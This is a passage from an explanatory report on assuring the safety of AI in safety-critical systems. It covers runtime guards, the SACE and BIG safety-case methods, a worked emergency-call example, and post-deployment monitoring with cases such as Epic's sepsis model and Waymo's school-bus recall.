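Where a guard needs machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guarding it with something simpler, and so on until the last guard is conventional. They also suggest giving the guard different sensors or a different kind of model from the component it guards. But the benefit of this diversity is difficult to measure. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If the second misses 10% of the people that the first misses, perhaps because both have trouble with dark clothing, both miss the same person once in 1,000 cases. To estimate that 10%, engineers need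 many of the first detector's misses, and collecting 100 of them takes about 10,000 pedestrians.

A more ambitious proposal would improve perception itself. The system would use its map to predict what the sensors should detect next, and treat a large error as a reason to look again. For example, if a pedestrian disappeared between two images, the system would check again because it had predicted that the pedestrian would still be there. Bloomfield and Rushby base this on a theory of human perception and present it as a longer-term challenge.

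The argument for guards is most convincing when a conventional instrument can measure the danger directly. The old gas detectors in the turbine hall measure methane independently of the camera, but no instrument at the crossing measures whether someone is about to walk into the road.

### Monitors and fallback

A runtime monitor can also check the conditions that the rest of the evidence depends on. If the developers trained and tested the pedestrian detector only in daylight, the car can measure the light and respond when it gets too dark. Other monitors compare incoming images with the training data or look for outputs that make no sense.

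Once the system detects the problem, it needs something safe to do. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the car hands control back to a human driver. This is a weak fallback close to a crossing, since some drivers take many seconds to respond. The car could slow down or stop instead. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers might need a conventional controller that can take over, even if it perhaps flies less efficiently.

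### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

Not every use of AI needs all these measures. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) classifies uses of AI on two scales.

The first scale classifies the technology by how far engineers can apply existing standards such as IEC 61508 to it. They may be able to apply them if a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the outputs, because the model can then be transparent and reasonably complete. A model that calculates methane concentration from infrared absorption might meet this condition. The standards would be much harder to apply to a large network that recognises the shape of a plume.

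The second scale is the usage level, which depends on the AI's final impact on the system. The report covers AI that carries out a safety function, AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function protects it, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Together, the two scales give a rough indication of the risk. If the gas camera alone controls when the valves close, both its technology and its usage level are unfavourable. Keeping the old detectors connected should make safety depend less on the camera, though the technology would stay the same.

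If engineers cannot show directly that a use of AI meets the existing standards, they choose the properties the AI needs and set acceptance criteria for three stages of building and running it. The report offers only guidance and leaves requirements to a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The usual approach to risk, set out in IEC 61508, is to make the design inherently safe first, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. TR 5469 gives methods only for the protective devices. Yet at the crossing, limiting the car to 20 km/h instead of 50 would cut the guard's braking distance from 21 metres to 5, however good the detector is.

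### Was it the right requirement?

Even perfect evidence that the detector meets its requirement would not show that the requirement is right. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that it is, and this assumption has to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. Justifying it separately is reasonable, but experience in aviation suggests that the assumption deserves at least as much attention as the model. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier step of checking that the requirements dealt with all the hazards. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor.

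The requirement for the crossing covers pedestrians who are "on or close to the crossing". Outside a school, children may run into the road between parked cars 20 metres from the crossing. A detector could miss all of them and still pass every test, because the engineers never required it to detect them. Parents and teachers could describe the children's behaviour in a few minutes, but AMLAS gives the engineers no specific reason to ask them.

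## How have technical, human and organisational evidence been combined in one safety case?

AMLAS, the York method for machine-learned components, starts from an existing safety requirement. The safety case for the whole system must justify that requirement and include evidence about the people who operate the system and the organisation that employs them. Several groups have proposed ways to combine this evidence. The proposals differ mainly in whether they analyse a machine in its surroundings, a design at a certain stage of maturity, or the work that people do.

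### SACE and the whole autonomous system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the companion to AMLAS for complete systems that make decisions without direct human control. Its eight stages run alongside a company's ordinary safety process. The table applies them to a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, a recurring example in the guidance.

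| Stage | What engineers do | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Describe what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | It shares corridors with staff and visitors, some walls are translucent, and a person loads the parcels |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find combinations of a decision and a state of the world that could cause harm | It keeps its speed and course with an object in its path |
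| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify behaviour that would control these hazards | It stops or changes course in time |
| 4. Safety requirements | Break the specification down for each part | Limits on sensor range, reaction time and braking distance |
| 5. Design | Choose a design that can meet the requirements, and justify it | A separate monitor can stop the motors |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design itself introduces | The laser sensor misses translucent walls, so engineers add a different type of sensor |
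| 7. Operation out of context | Plan for conditions outside the operating domain | It stops and calls an operator if it ends up outdoors |
| 8. Verification | Test the system against its requirements | Staged encounters, in simulation and in real corridors |

The second stage compares the actual state of the world with the system's representation of it. If an object blocks the corridor and the robot has not detected it, the robot may drive into it. The robot may also detect the object and still carry on. Testing the detector's accuracy would reveal only the first problem. Detecting something that isn't there can be dangerous too, as when a self-driving car stops at a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist and another car hits it from behind.

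SACE uses human evidence in several places. The first stage defines which tasks belong to people. Requirements can protect people's attention. In the guidance's example, an insulin pump's alarms must not unnecessarily distract intensive care nurses from their other tasks. In the seventh stage, if the system hands control to a person, engineers must consider how long the handover takes and whether the person still has enough practice. A driver needs about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering, according to the guidance. Bias can enter through the description of the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues advise the developers of a shuttle bus to list children and adults separately, because a single entry for "people" could hide important differences.

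SACE gives less attention to organisational evidence. None of its eight stages deals specifically with staffing or management, and its activities end before the system goes into use. It also leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. That definition is hard to agree on. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority.

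The most detailed account of using SACE comes from the nuclear industry. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes applying it to a robotic glovebox, a sealed container in which two robot arms process radioactive samples. The hardware was real, but the AI that would make the decisions was hypothetical, and the team had completed the first two stages when they wrote the paper. Analysing the decisions produced so many possible outcomes that the team rated their severity and concentrated on those that could harm people. SACE gave no guidance on how to check that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review. This check would be much harder on a street than in a sealed box with controlled pressure, humidity and lighting. Two of the six authors also helped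 to write SACE, so their praise for it is less credible than their criticisms.

In *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, King and Nair (2025) applied SACE to a demonstrator for the defence sector. They had struggled to find evidence that anyone had used it on real systems before. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE to railway systems at the concept stage, so that a company can judge whether a system is feasible before investing heavily.

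### The BIG argument and fairness between groups

SACE requires somebody to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and for whom. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts that decision at the top of the safety case. BIG stands for balanced (the argument weighs safety against other ethical concerns), integrated (it connects the social and technical evidence) and grounded (it builds on established safety practice).

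The safety case has three main levels. An ethics argument at the top asks whether using the system is acceptable, considering who benefits and who bears the risks. This argument depends on a system argument, which follows SACE and depends in turn on an argument about each model. AMLAS provides the model argument if the model has a specific purpose. A general-purpose model, such as a language model, needs a separate argument about its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

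A model that recommends treatment for sepsis shows how the lower levels connect. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. In 2,160 test cases, the original model recommended a large change 35% of the time, while doctors had made one 3% of the time. The rate fell to 8% after the engineers added a penalty for such changes to the model's training and gave the model information about the relative change in dose. An assessor can therefore trace the hazard at the bedside to a specific term in the training formula. However, this is still nearly three times the doctors' rate, and the comparison does not show whether patients would do better.

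The ethics argument uses four principles from medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and act justly. The first three feed into the argument about justice. It has to show that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected. Two of its claims concern groups directly:

- no group bears the risks of the system without sharing in its benefits;
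- using the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

If the developers cannot satisfy everyone, they must justify the trade-off openly. Equity also matters in the training data. Legally protected characteristics such as sex can be too broad to reveal the people a model treats badly, so Habli and colleagues describe a method for finding examples unlike most of the others, which the model is more likely to misclassify. An engineer who finds such a group can then consider in the ethics argument whether its members bear an unfair share of the risk.

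The system argument covers staffing and everyday work, such as whether an automated ferry has enough crew to assist the automation. A FRAM analysis of intravenous drugs in intensive care found that nurses sometimes give a drug in an emergency before the doctor has written the prescription. An AI that required an electronic prescription first would take away this flexibility, and no test of the model's accuracy would reveal the problem.

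Habli and colleagues illustrate the parts of their argument with different systems, including a robot that helps people dress, a satellite that detects wildfires and the sepsis model. They do not apply all the levels to any one system, so it is unclear how much work a complete case would take, or how often the ethics argument would change a design. They call the need for case studies urgent.

### DNV's system model and modular claims

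DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance and risk management services, has a recommended practice for assuring AI, DNV-RP-0671, and published a position paper in line with it in March 2026. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* covers four levels: the AI component, the system that contains it, the operational context and governance. Organisational evidence has its own place at the governance level.

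According to DNV (2026), analysts first build a model of how the AI interacts with people, equipment and its surroundings. They divide the risks into manageable modules and link each claim to its evidence and assumptions. They then keep the evidence up to date while the system is in use.

In the hydrogen refuelling system, one module could contain the claim that the AI detects 90% of leaks when the wind is within the tested range. Another could contain the claim that staff check the pressure themselves when the wind is outside it. If the developers retrain the model, the company re-examines only the first module and any others that rely on it. This saves work, but as Leveson and Thomas would recognise, dividing a system into parts can hide how the parts interact. DNV's system model should show these interactions if the analysts draw it before they divide the risks and return to it afterwards.

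DNV concludes that a one-time assessment is no longer enough. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since continuous assurance means more work for assurance companies, but the conclusion may still be right because models and their surroundings change. DNV says it is already working with companies on this, but it named no system and gave no results when it announced the paper.

### The Dutch framework for designs in progress

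Designers often make the important decisions before they have evidence about people. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a seven-step cycle intended to prevent this, which designers repeat as the technology matures. They use it to assess a planned operation, including the AI, its operators and their procedures, at a given technology readiness level and human readiness level.

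In each cycle, assessors choose critical scenarios and rate the design in ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and social and environmental sustainability. They rate each area green if it is acceptable, orange if it is tolerable given trade-offs with other areas, and red if it is unacceptable. They then consider all the ratings together, including how uncertain they are. The designers either change the design and repeat the cycle at the same level, or develop it in more detail for the next level. The process produces a rated design rather than a safety argument, but its records can later support certification.

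Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on a prototype that helps air traffic controllers decide the order of aircraft. Suppose such a tool were rated green for efficiency but orange for human factors because controllers could not tell why it had changed the order. Improving the display at this stage would cost much less than improving it after installation. The framework covers bias under accountability, which includes preventing and correcting unfair effects. The colours avoid false precision, but an orange rating for safety may be far more serious than one for efficiency, so the assessors still have to argue about the trade-off. The findings from the prototype are qualitative, and the framework excludes generative AI and AI that keeps learning in use.

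### People, technology, organisation and regulation

Vatn and Myklebust add regulation to the HTO framework as a fourth element. They use a work activity as the unit of analysis and prescribe no sequence of steps. They describe the human element at four levels: a body that uses energy, a mind that processes information, an individual with a history and a member of social groups. For someone answering emergency calls at night, these levels would cover fatigue, attention, experience and what colleagues think of people who overrule the AI.

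Vatn and Myklebust treat regulation separately because it affects how organisations develop and use AI. The Welsh ambulance project, where most of the time went on questions about data, supports this choice. They also argue that an organisation can no longer separate developing a system from using it. If developers keep retraining a model, user testing has no natural end, so AI experts and users have to keep working together. Their article is theoretical and does not report a trial. The framework seems most useful for checking whether another method has left something out.

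| Approach | Stages of the lifecycle | Bias | People and organisation | Use on a real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACE | Concept to verification, before use | Through the description of the operating domain | Tasks, handover and monitoring; little on management | Glovebox with a hypothetical AI; underwater demonstrator |
| BIG argument | Whole life | Claims about fairness between groups, and checks of the data | Oversight, everyday work and staffing | Different parts on different systems |
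| DNV | Whole life | Fairness as a general concern | People in the system model; governance as a separate level | None named |
| Dutch framework | Design, from early concept to high readiness | Under accountability | Separate ratings for human factors, responsibility and liability | Air traffic control prototype |
| Extended HTO | Whole life | No specific method | The main subject, together with regulation | None |

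### A short combined case for emergency calls

Suppose that an ambulance service uses an AI that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest, so that the call gets the highest priority. The top claim is that at most 10% of cardiac arrests go unrecognised, both among fluent callers and among callers with a language barrier. Four claims support it. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

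| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It misses at most 8% of arrests in each group, if handlers ask the standard questions in full on at least 90% of calls | Tests on local recordings that the developer has not seen, with separate results for each group and for calls with skipped questions | Developer |
| Call handler | Handlers act on 95% of alerts and recognise half of the arrests that the model misses | Staged calls during ordinary shifts | Training manager |
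| Staffing | Ten handlers are on duty, which gives them time to ask the questions in full | Rosters compared with log-in records, and a weekly sample of recordings | Control-room manager |
| Accountability | One director must approve every new model and every staffing cut, and can switch the AI off | The supplier's contract, records of past decisions, and a rehearsal | That director |

The claim about the model is technical, but it includes a condition about the handlers because the model can use only what is said on the call. If the handler skips the question about breathing, the caller may never mention that the patient is gasping. Suppose the model misses 5% of arrests when handlers ask the questions in full and 25% when they don't.

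To save money, the service then cuts the shift from ten handlers to eight. If 60 calls an hour arrive at random and last six minutes on average, the average wait rises from 9 seconds to 64, according to the standard formula for a shared queue. The handlers see the queue growing and start to hurry. They skip more questions when the caller has a language barrier, because those calls take longer.

| | Ten handlers | Eight handlers |
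|---|---|---|
| Questions asked in full, fluent callers | 96% | 75% |
| Questions asked in full, callers with a language barrier | 90% | 50% |
| Model misses, fluent callers | 5.8% | 10% |
| Model misses, callers with a language barrier | 7% | 15% |
| Unrecognised arrests, fluent callers | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Unrecognised arrests, callers with a language barrier | 8.2% | 11.8% |

The condition in the claim about the model now fails for both groups, so the claim no longer guarantees anything about this control room. The model misses more than 8% of arrests in each group, although nobody has changed it and the developer's test report is still accurate. The top claim fails for callers with a language barrier. If these callers account for a tenth of all arrests, 9.7% of arrests go unrecognised overall, so a service that looked only at the average would think it was still within the limit.

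These figures assume that the handlers respond to the AI as well as before. If they also ignore 10% of the alerts instead of 5%, the unrecognised share rises to 14% for fluent callers and 16% for the others. The longer wait does further harm by delaying treatment.

The service could use a remedy from SACE, which lets engineers define a reduced operating domain for conditions in which the full one would be unsafe. For example, when fewer than ten handlers are on duty, the software could prevent a handler from closing a call until the questions about consciousness and breathing are answered. This would make the queue longer, so the service would have to test the change first.

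Call handlers miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, so fluent callers and callers with a language barrier might both still be better off than with no AI. But the staffing cut adds almost twice as much risk for callers with a language barrier. The ethics part of the BIG argument would require the service to justify this difference to those callers or their representatives. A safety case with a single limit for everyone would not require that justification.

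### Who answers for each claim?

In this example, one company might train the model, a second might sell it as part of its dispatch software, and the ambulance service would operate it. The developer knows that the questions matter but never sees the roster, and the control-room manager who draws it up may not know that it affects the model. A claim with a condition therefore needs one person responsible for the claim, another for the condition, and a contract that obliges them to inform each other. The software supplier has to pass the condition on to the ambulance service and report any breach to the developer.

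*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, proposes diagrams for finding gaps of this kind. It distinguishes four senses of responsibility. A person can have a task or duty, help cause an outcome, be legally liable for it, or be morally answerable for it, meaning that others may reasonably ask for a justification. An AI can help cause harm but cannot be morally answerable for it. The first diagram shows who should do what. Analysts then mark each task with words such as "late", "insufficient" or "incorrect" and work out who would bear the consequences.

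Ryan and colleagues tried this on an AI that predicts complications of diabetes. The training data had about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones, and about 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. Clinic staff had kept these records to treat patients, and nobody was responsible for making them suitable for training an AI. After their analysis, Ryan and colleagues explicitly gave the developer the task of compensating for the missing data. The analysis also gives doctors a reason to question predictions for more deprived patients. A doctor who didn't know about the gaps in the data could become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for an error that began in the data.

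Call handlers could easily end up in the same position. If a cardiac arrest goes unrecognised, the call recording will show that the handler skipped a question, while the decision to reduce staffing on that shift will be in the minutes of a meeting held months earlier. A reasonable rule is to make people responsible only for claims whose failure they can notice and act on. Handlers can do neither when a claim about staffing levels fails.

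The developer may not be able to guarantee its own claim either. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on language models that another company can update without notice. If the call system used such a model, the developer could not promise that the service was running the version it had tested, unless the contract fixed the version. Lee and colleagues also propose that developers build the safety case, a regulator or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep approved versions for auditors. They illustrate their approach with a government system for evaluating tenders, where mistakes are costly but rarely fatal.

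Ryan and colleagues add that, after an accident, lawyers can use a safety case to establish who neglected the duties it assigned. This gives everyone an incentive to take their duties seriously, but also to word their claims as narrowly as possible. A developer might promise only that the model performs well "on calls of adequate quality", which would be useless to a control-room manager. An independent reviewer should reject conditions that nobody can check. Experts have commented positively on the diagrams, but Ryan and colleagues still need to test them on a real safety case.

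### Can anyone review a case that covers everything?

A safety case that covers the model, the staff, the organisation and fairness may become too large for anyone to review properly. SACE alone has 31 activities. In its decision analysis, a delivery robot has four options when an object may be in its path. The object can be there or not, and the robot can believe either, which gives up to 16 combinations. A system with 100 such decisions would have up to 1,600 combinations, and three environmental conditions with two states each would raise that to 12,800. Checking these at two minutes each would take one reviewer almost eleven working weeks. The reviewer would also need to check the documents that AMLAS requires for each learned component.

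Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. A larger case makes this more likely, because people who cannot read everything start checking whether documents exist instead of whether they are right.

If the safety case left out the human and organisational evidence, the ambulance service would still have rosters, training records and a data protection assessment, but in separate files with separate reviewers. The documentation would be just as long in total, and nobody would be responsible for noticing that the roster affects the model.

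The proposals include two ways to reduce the work. One is to concentrate on severe outcomes, as Mulvana and colleagues did with the glovebox. The other is to divide the case into modules, so that a machine learning specialist reviews the model and a human factors specialist reviews the handlers' work. The emergency call example shows the danger of relying on modules alone. The first specialist would find the test results sound and the second might approve the training, but the staffing cut could still invalidate both conclusions.

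One reviewer should therefore be responsible for the conditions that connect the modules. There are usually far fewer of these conditions than claims. In the emergency call case, a list of them might include the number of handlers, the share of calls with complete questions, the version of the model and the mix of languages among callers. The list would fit on one page, and the director could be required to consult it before approving a change. Drawing it up is the difficult part, because it takes someone who knows both how the model works and what handlers do when the queue gets long.

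## How is assurance kept valid after deployment?

The one-page list of conditions for the emergency-call AI could be out of date within months. The developer may release a new model. More people may call over poor internet connections, making the audio less like the test recordings. Call handlers who have learned to trust the alerts may listen less closely, and the service may merge with a neighbouring one that runs shorter shifts. All of this can happen without anything breaking, and after a year or two the approved safety case may no longer match the system in use.

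### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis warning model with the many false alerts came from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, which released it in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients who stayed at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it scored a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung institute.

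Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies and got 0.65, so Michigan's result was not an exception. Some of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis, which it identified from billing codes. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little.

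In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on their own records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but results varied a good deal between sites.

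| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began before the model could give a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have had more false alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. A hospital should therefore test the model on its own patients before showing anyone its alerts.

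It also has to keep checking afterwards. The last row of the table depends on the laboratory, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. If the laboratory slows down, more patients will develop sepsis before the model can warn anyone, but a test of the model alone would show no change. A good AUC also does not establish that patients benefit, and the 2026 study did not try to measure deaths.

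### From assumptions to limits

Monitoring works best if it starts from the safety case. Before the system goes live, its owners list the assumptions that the argument depends on, choose something measurable for each, and set a limit at which they will act. For the emergency-call AI, the list might look like this. (The limits are invented.)

| Subject | Assumption | Indicator | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
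| Model | It misses at most 8% of cardiac arrests | Arrests that ambulance crews confirm but the model did not flag | 12 or more of the last 80 |
| Inputs | Calls resemble the test recordings | Share of calls with poor sound or an unfamiliar language | Twice the share in the tests |
| Each group | The 8% limit also holds for callers with a language barrier | The same count of misses, for these callers only | 12 or more of their last 80 |
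| Handlers | They check alerts and act on 95% of them | Share of alerts they override | Below 2% or above 8% |
| Handlers | They ask the standard questions in full | A weekly sample of recordings | Below 90% in either group |
| Organisation | Ten handlers are on duty, and the tested model is running | Log-in records and the model's version number | Any shift below ten, or any unannounced version |

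The override rate also has a lower limit, because a low rate may mean that handlers have stopped checking. Smith Institute's *Trustworthy AI series, part three* recommends setting limits by how much risk the operation can tolerate, not by convenience. Limits also have to allow for chance. If the service handles 80 cardiac arrests a month and the model misses 8%, it will miss about six a month on average, and chance alone will produce 12 or more misses about once in 40 months. If the limit is set at 12 and the miss rate doubles to 16%, the service will investigate in 64% of months, so it will probably notice the change within a month or two.

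Callers with a language barrier account for a tenth of the arrests, so collecting 80 cases from them takes ten months. A model could fail these callers for that long before the service had enough cases to detect it. The service could shorten the delay by pooling its figures with other services or by staging test calls in these callers' languages.

When an indicator crosses its limit, somebody has to find out why before choosing a remedy. Retraining the model would be a waste of effort if it misses more arrests because handlers skip questions. There are three broad remedies:

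- Restrict the system. This is often the fastest remedy. When Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, found in 2026 that its cars might drive into floodwater, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. For a fault at closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving.
- Retrain the model or change the procedure. The Smith Institute treats retraining as a controlled change, in which engineers replay past cases, retest the difficult ones and update the evidence before release.
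- Withdraw the system. This is safe only if the staff can still do the work without it, so the service should rehearse it.

### Failures that nobody notices

A missed case can be harder to notice than a false alert, because it can look like any other call, whereas someone who responds to a false alert finds nothing wrong. When the ground truth, meaning what was actually happening, is learned late or never, a model can get worse while everyone remains confident in it.

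Sometimes the ground truth is available only after a delay. For example, nobody can score a prediction of 30-day survival until 30 days have passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well the model predicts five-day survival, as an early warning. This works as long as whatever worsens the long-term predictions also worsens the short-term ones.

In other cases nobody collects it. If one call in 100 concerns a cardiac arrest and the model misses 8% of them, a reviewer who listens to calls that triggered no alert will find about one missed arrest in every 1,240 calls. At six minutes a call, that is more than 120 hours of listening. Matching calls with the ambulance crews' records would take far less work, but somebody has to arrange it before deployment.

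Acting on a prediction can also change the evidence of whether it was correct. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines what happens when doctors respond to a warning and prevent the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in ten of them. The records show 20 correct warnings instead of 30, so the model looks worse than it is. If developers retrain it on these records, it will learn that patients like those ten do not need a warning.

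The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as a case only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, though the rate of sepsis at the four sites did not change after they introduced the model. Running both versions silently, without alerting staff, would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not switch them off.

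### Safety cases that change with the system

If each indicator is tied to an assumption, a change in the indicator should change the safety case. Lee and colleagues propose linking each claim to live measurements, so that new test and monitoring results update the case automatically. DNV would also have companies re-evaluate the underlying risks and requirements. In the emergency-call example, software could mark the claim about the model as unsupported whenever handlers ask the questions in full on fewer than 90% of calls. The responsible director would then have to bring the rate back to at least 90% or restrict the AI.

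Software can update the numbers in an assurance case, but it cannot determine whether the argument still makes sense or track a hazard that nobody thought of. A dashboard that shows every claim as green may therefore be less reassuring than it looks. Someone still needs to reread the whole case from time to time, particularly after an incident elsewhere.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical devices present a legal difficulty as well. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily be such a change. A law of December 2022 therefore lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for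 a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically. FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. Only 28 of 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

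Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version for each subgroup, within a set margin.

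Fixed targets protect better than comparisons with the previous version, which allow a slow decline. If the margin were two percentage points, five updates in a row could each pass and together lower a subgroup's performance by ten points, while the overall result might still meet its target. A plan should therefore also set a fixed minimum for each subgroup. The plan can only cover changes that the manufacturer foresees, so it does not address a slower laboratory or a smaller staff.

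### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how the new method interfered with an older feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The older feature had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed.

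Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

People outside Waymo were also watching its cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA five of the violations occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

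According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers set a low standard. But the recall had corrected the software, and this error came from the remote assistant, so Waymo would need a separate indicator for how often its assistants answer wrongly.

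*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had declared the fix complete. This may be partly because NHTSA counted later incidents over a much longer period, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. The January case also suggests that some of the later incidents had other causes. To judge the fix, the agency needs the rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix.

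Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging after 12 citations in under two months, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a witness or a camera. NHTSA had reached no conclusion when it opened the inquiry.

The monitoring found the fault quickly, but Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to correct it. The recall report mentions no restriction in the meantime. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were arriving and leaving, and the January incident happened at 7:55 on a school morning. Waymo's later restrictions for floods and construction zones suggest it could have restricted driving near schools too.

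### The cost of watching, and the pace of updates

A gradual release might not have caught the fault either. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so twelve citations in nine weeks is about one per 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had first tried the release on a tenth of its fleet for a week, it would have had about a seven in eight chance of receiving no citation. Staging an encounter with a school bus for every release would be a better check, and Waymo did test its software with Austin's buses in December, after the recall.

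Monitoring also takes staff time. For the emergency-call AI, checking just one row of the table would mean listening to 100 recordings a week from each of the two groups of callers. That would take 20 hours a week, or half a full-time job. Small organisations could share some of the work. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system analysed its own patients and shared only the results.

Review can easily fall behind. If a developer releases a model every month and each independent review takes six weeks, one team can review only eight of the year's twelve models. The second version of Epic's model had been available for more than three years when the first independent study of it at several health systems appeared. Developers could wait for a review of each version before releasing the next, except for urgent safety fixes, but the delay can leave people with the worse model. In August 2025,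 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model, while 95 used the second.

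## What do regulators and standards now ask for?

As of December 2026, most of what regulators and standards committees have written specifically about AI in safety-critical systems is in draft, voluntary or not yet in force. The duties companies already have come mainly from older rules that apply to any equipment.

Laws are binding, but a standard such as IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A company that departs from a recognised standard usually has to show that its own method is as good. Guidance is advice, and a draft can change before anyone has to follow it.

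### The EU AI Act

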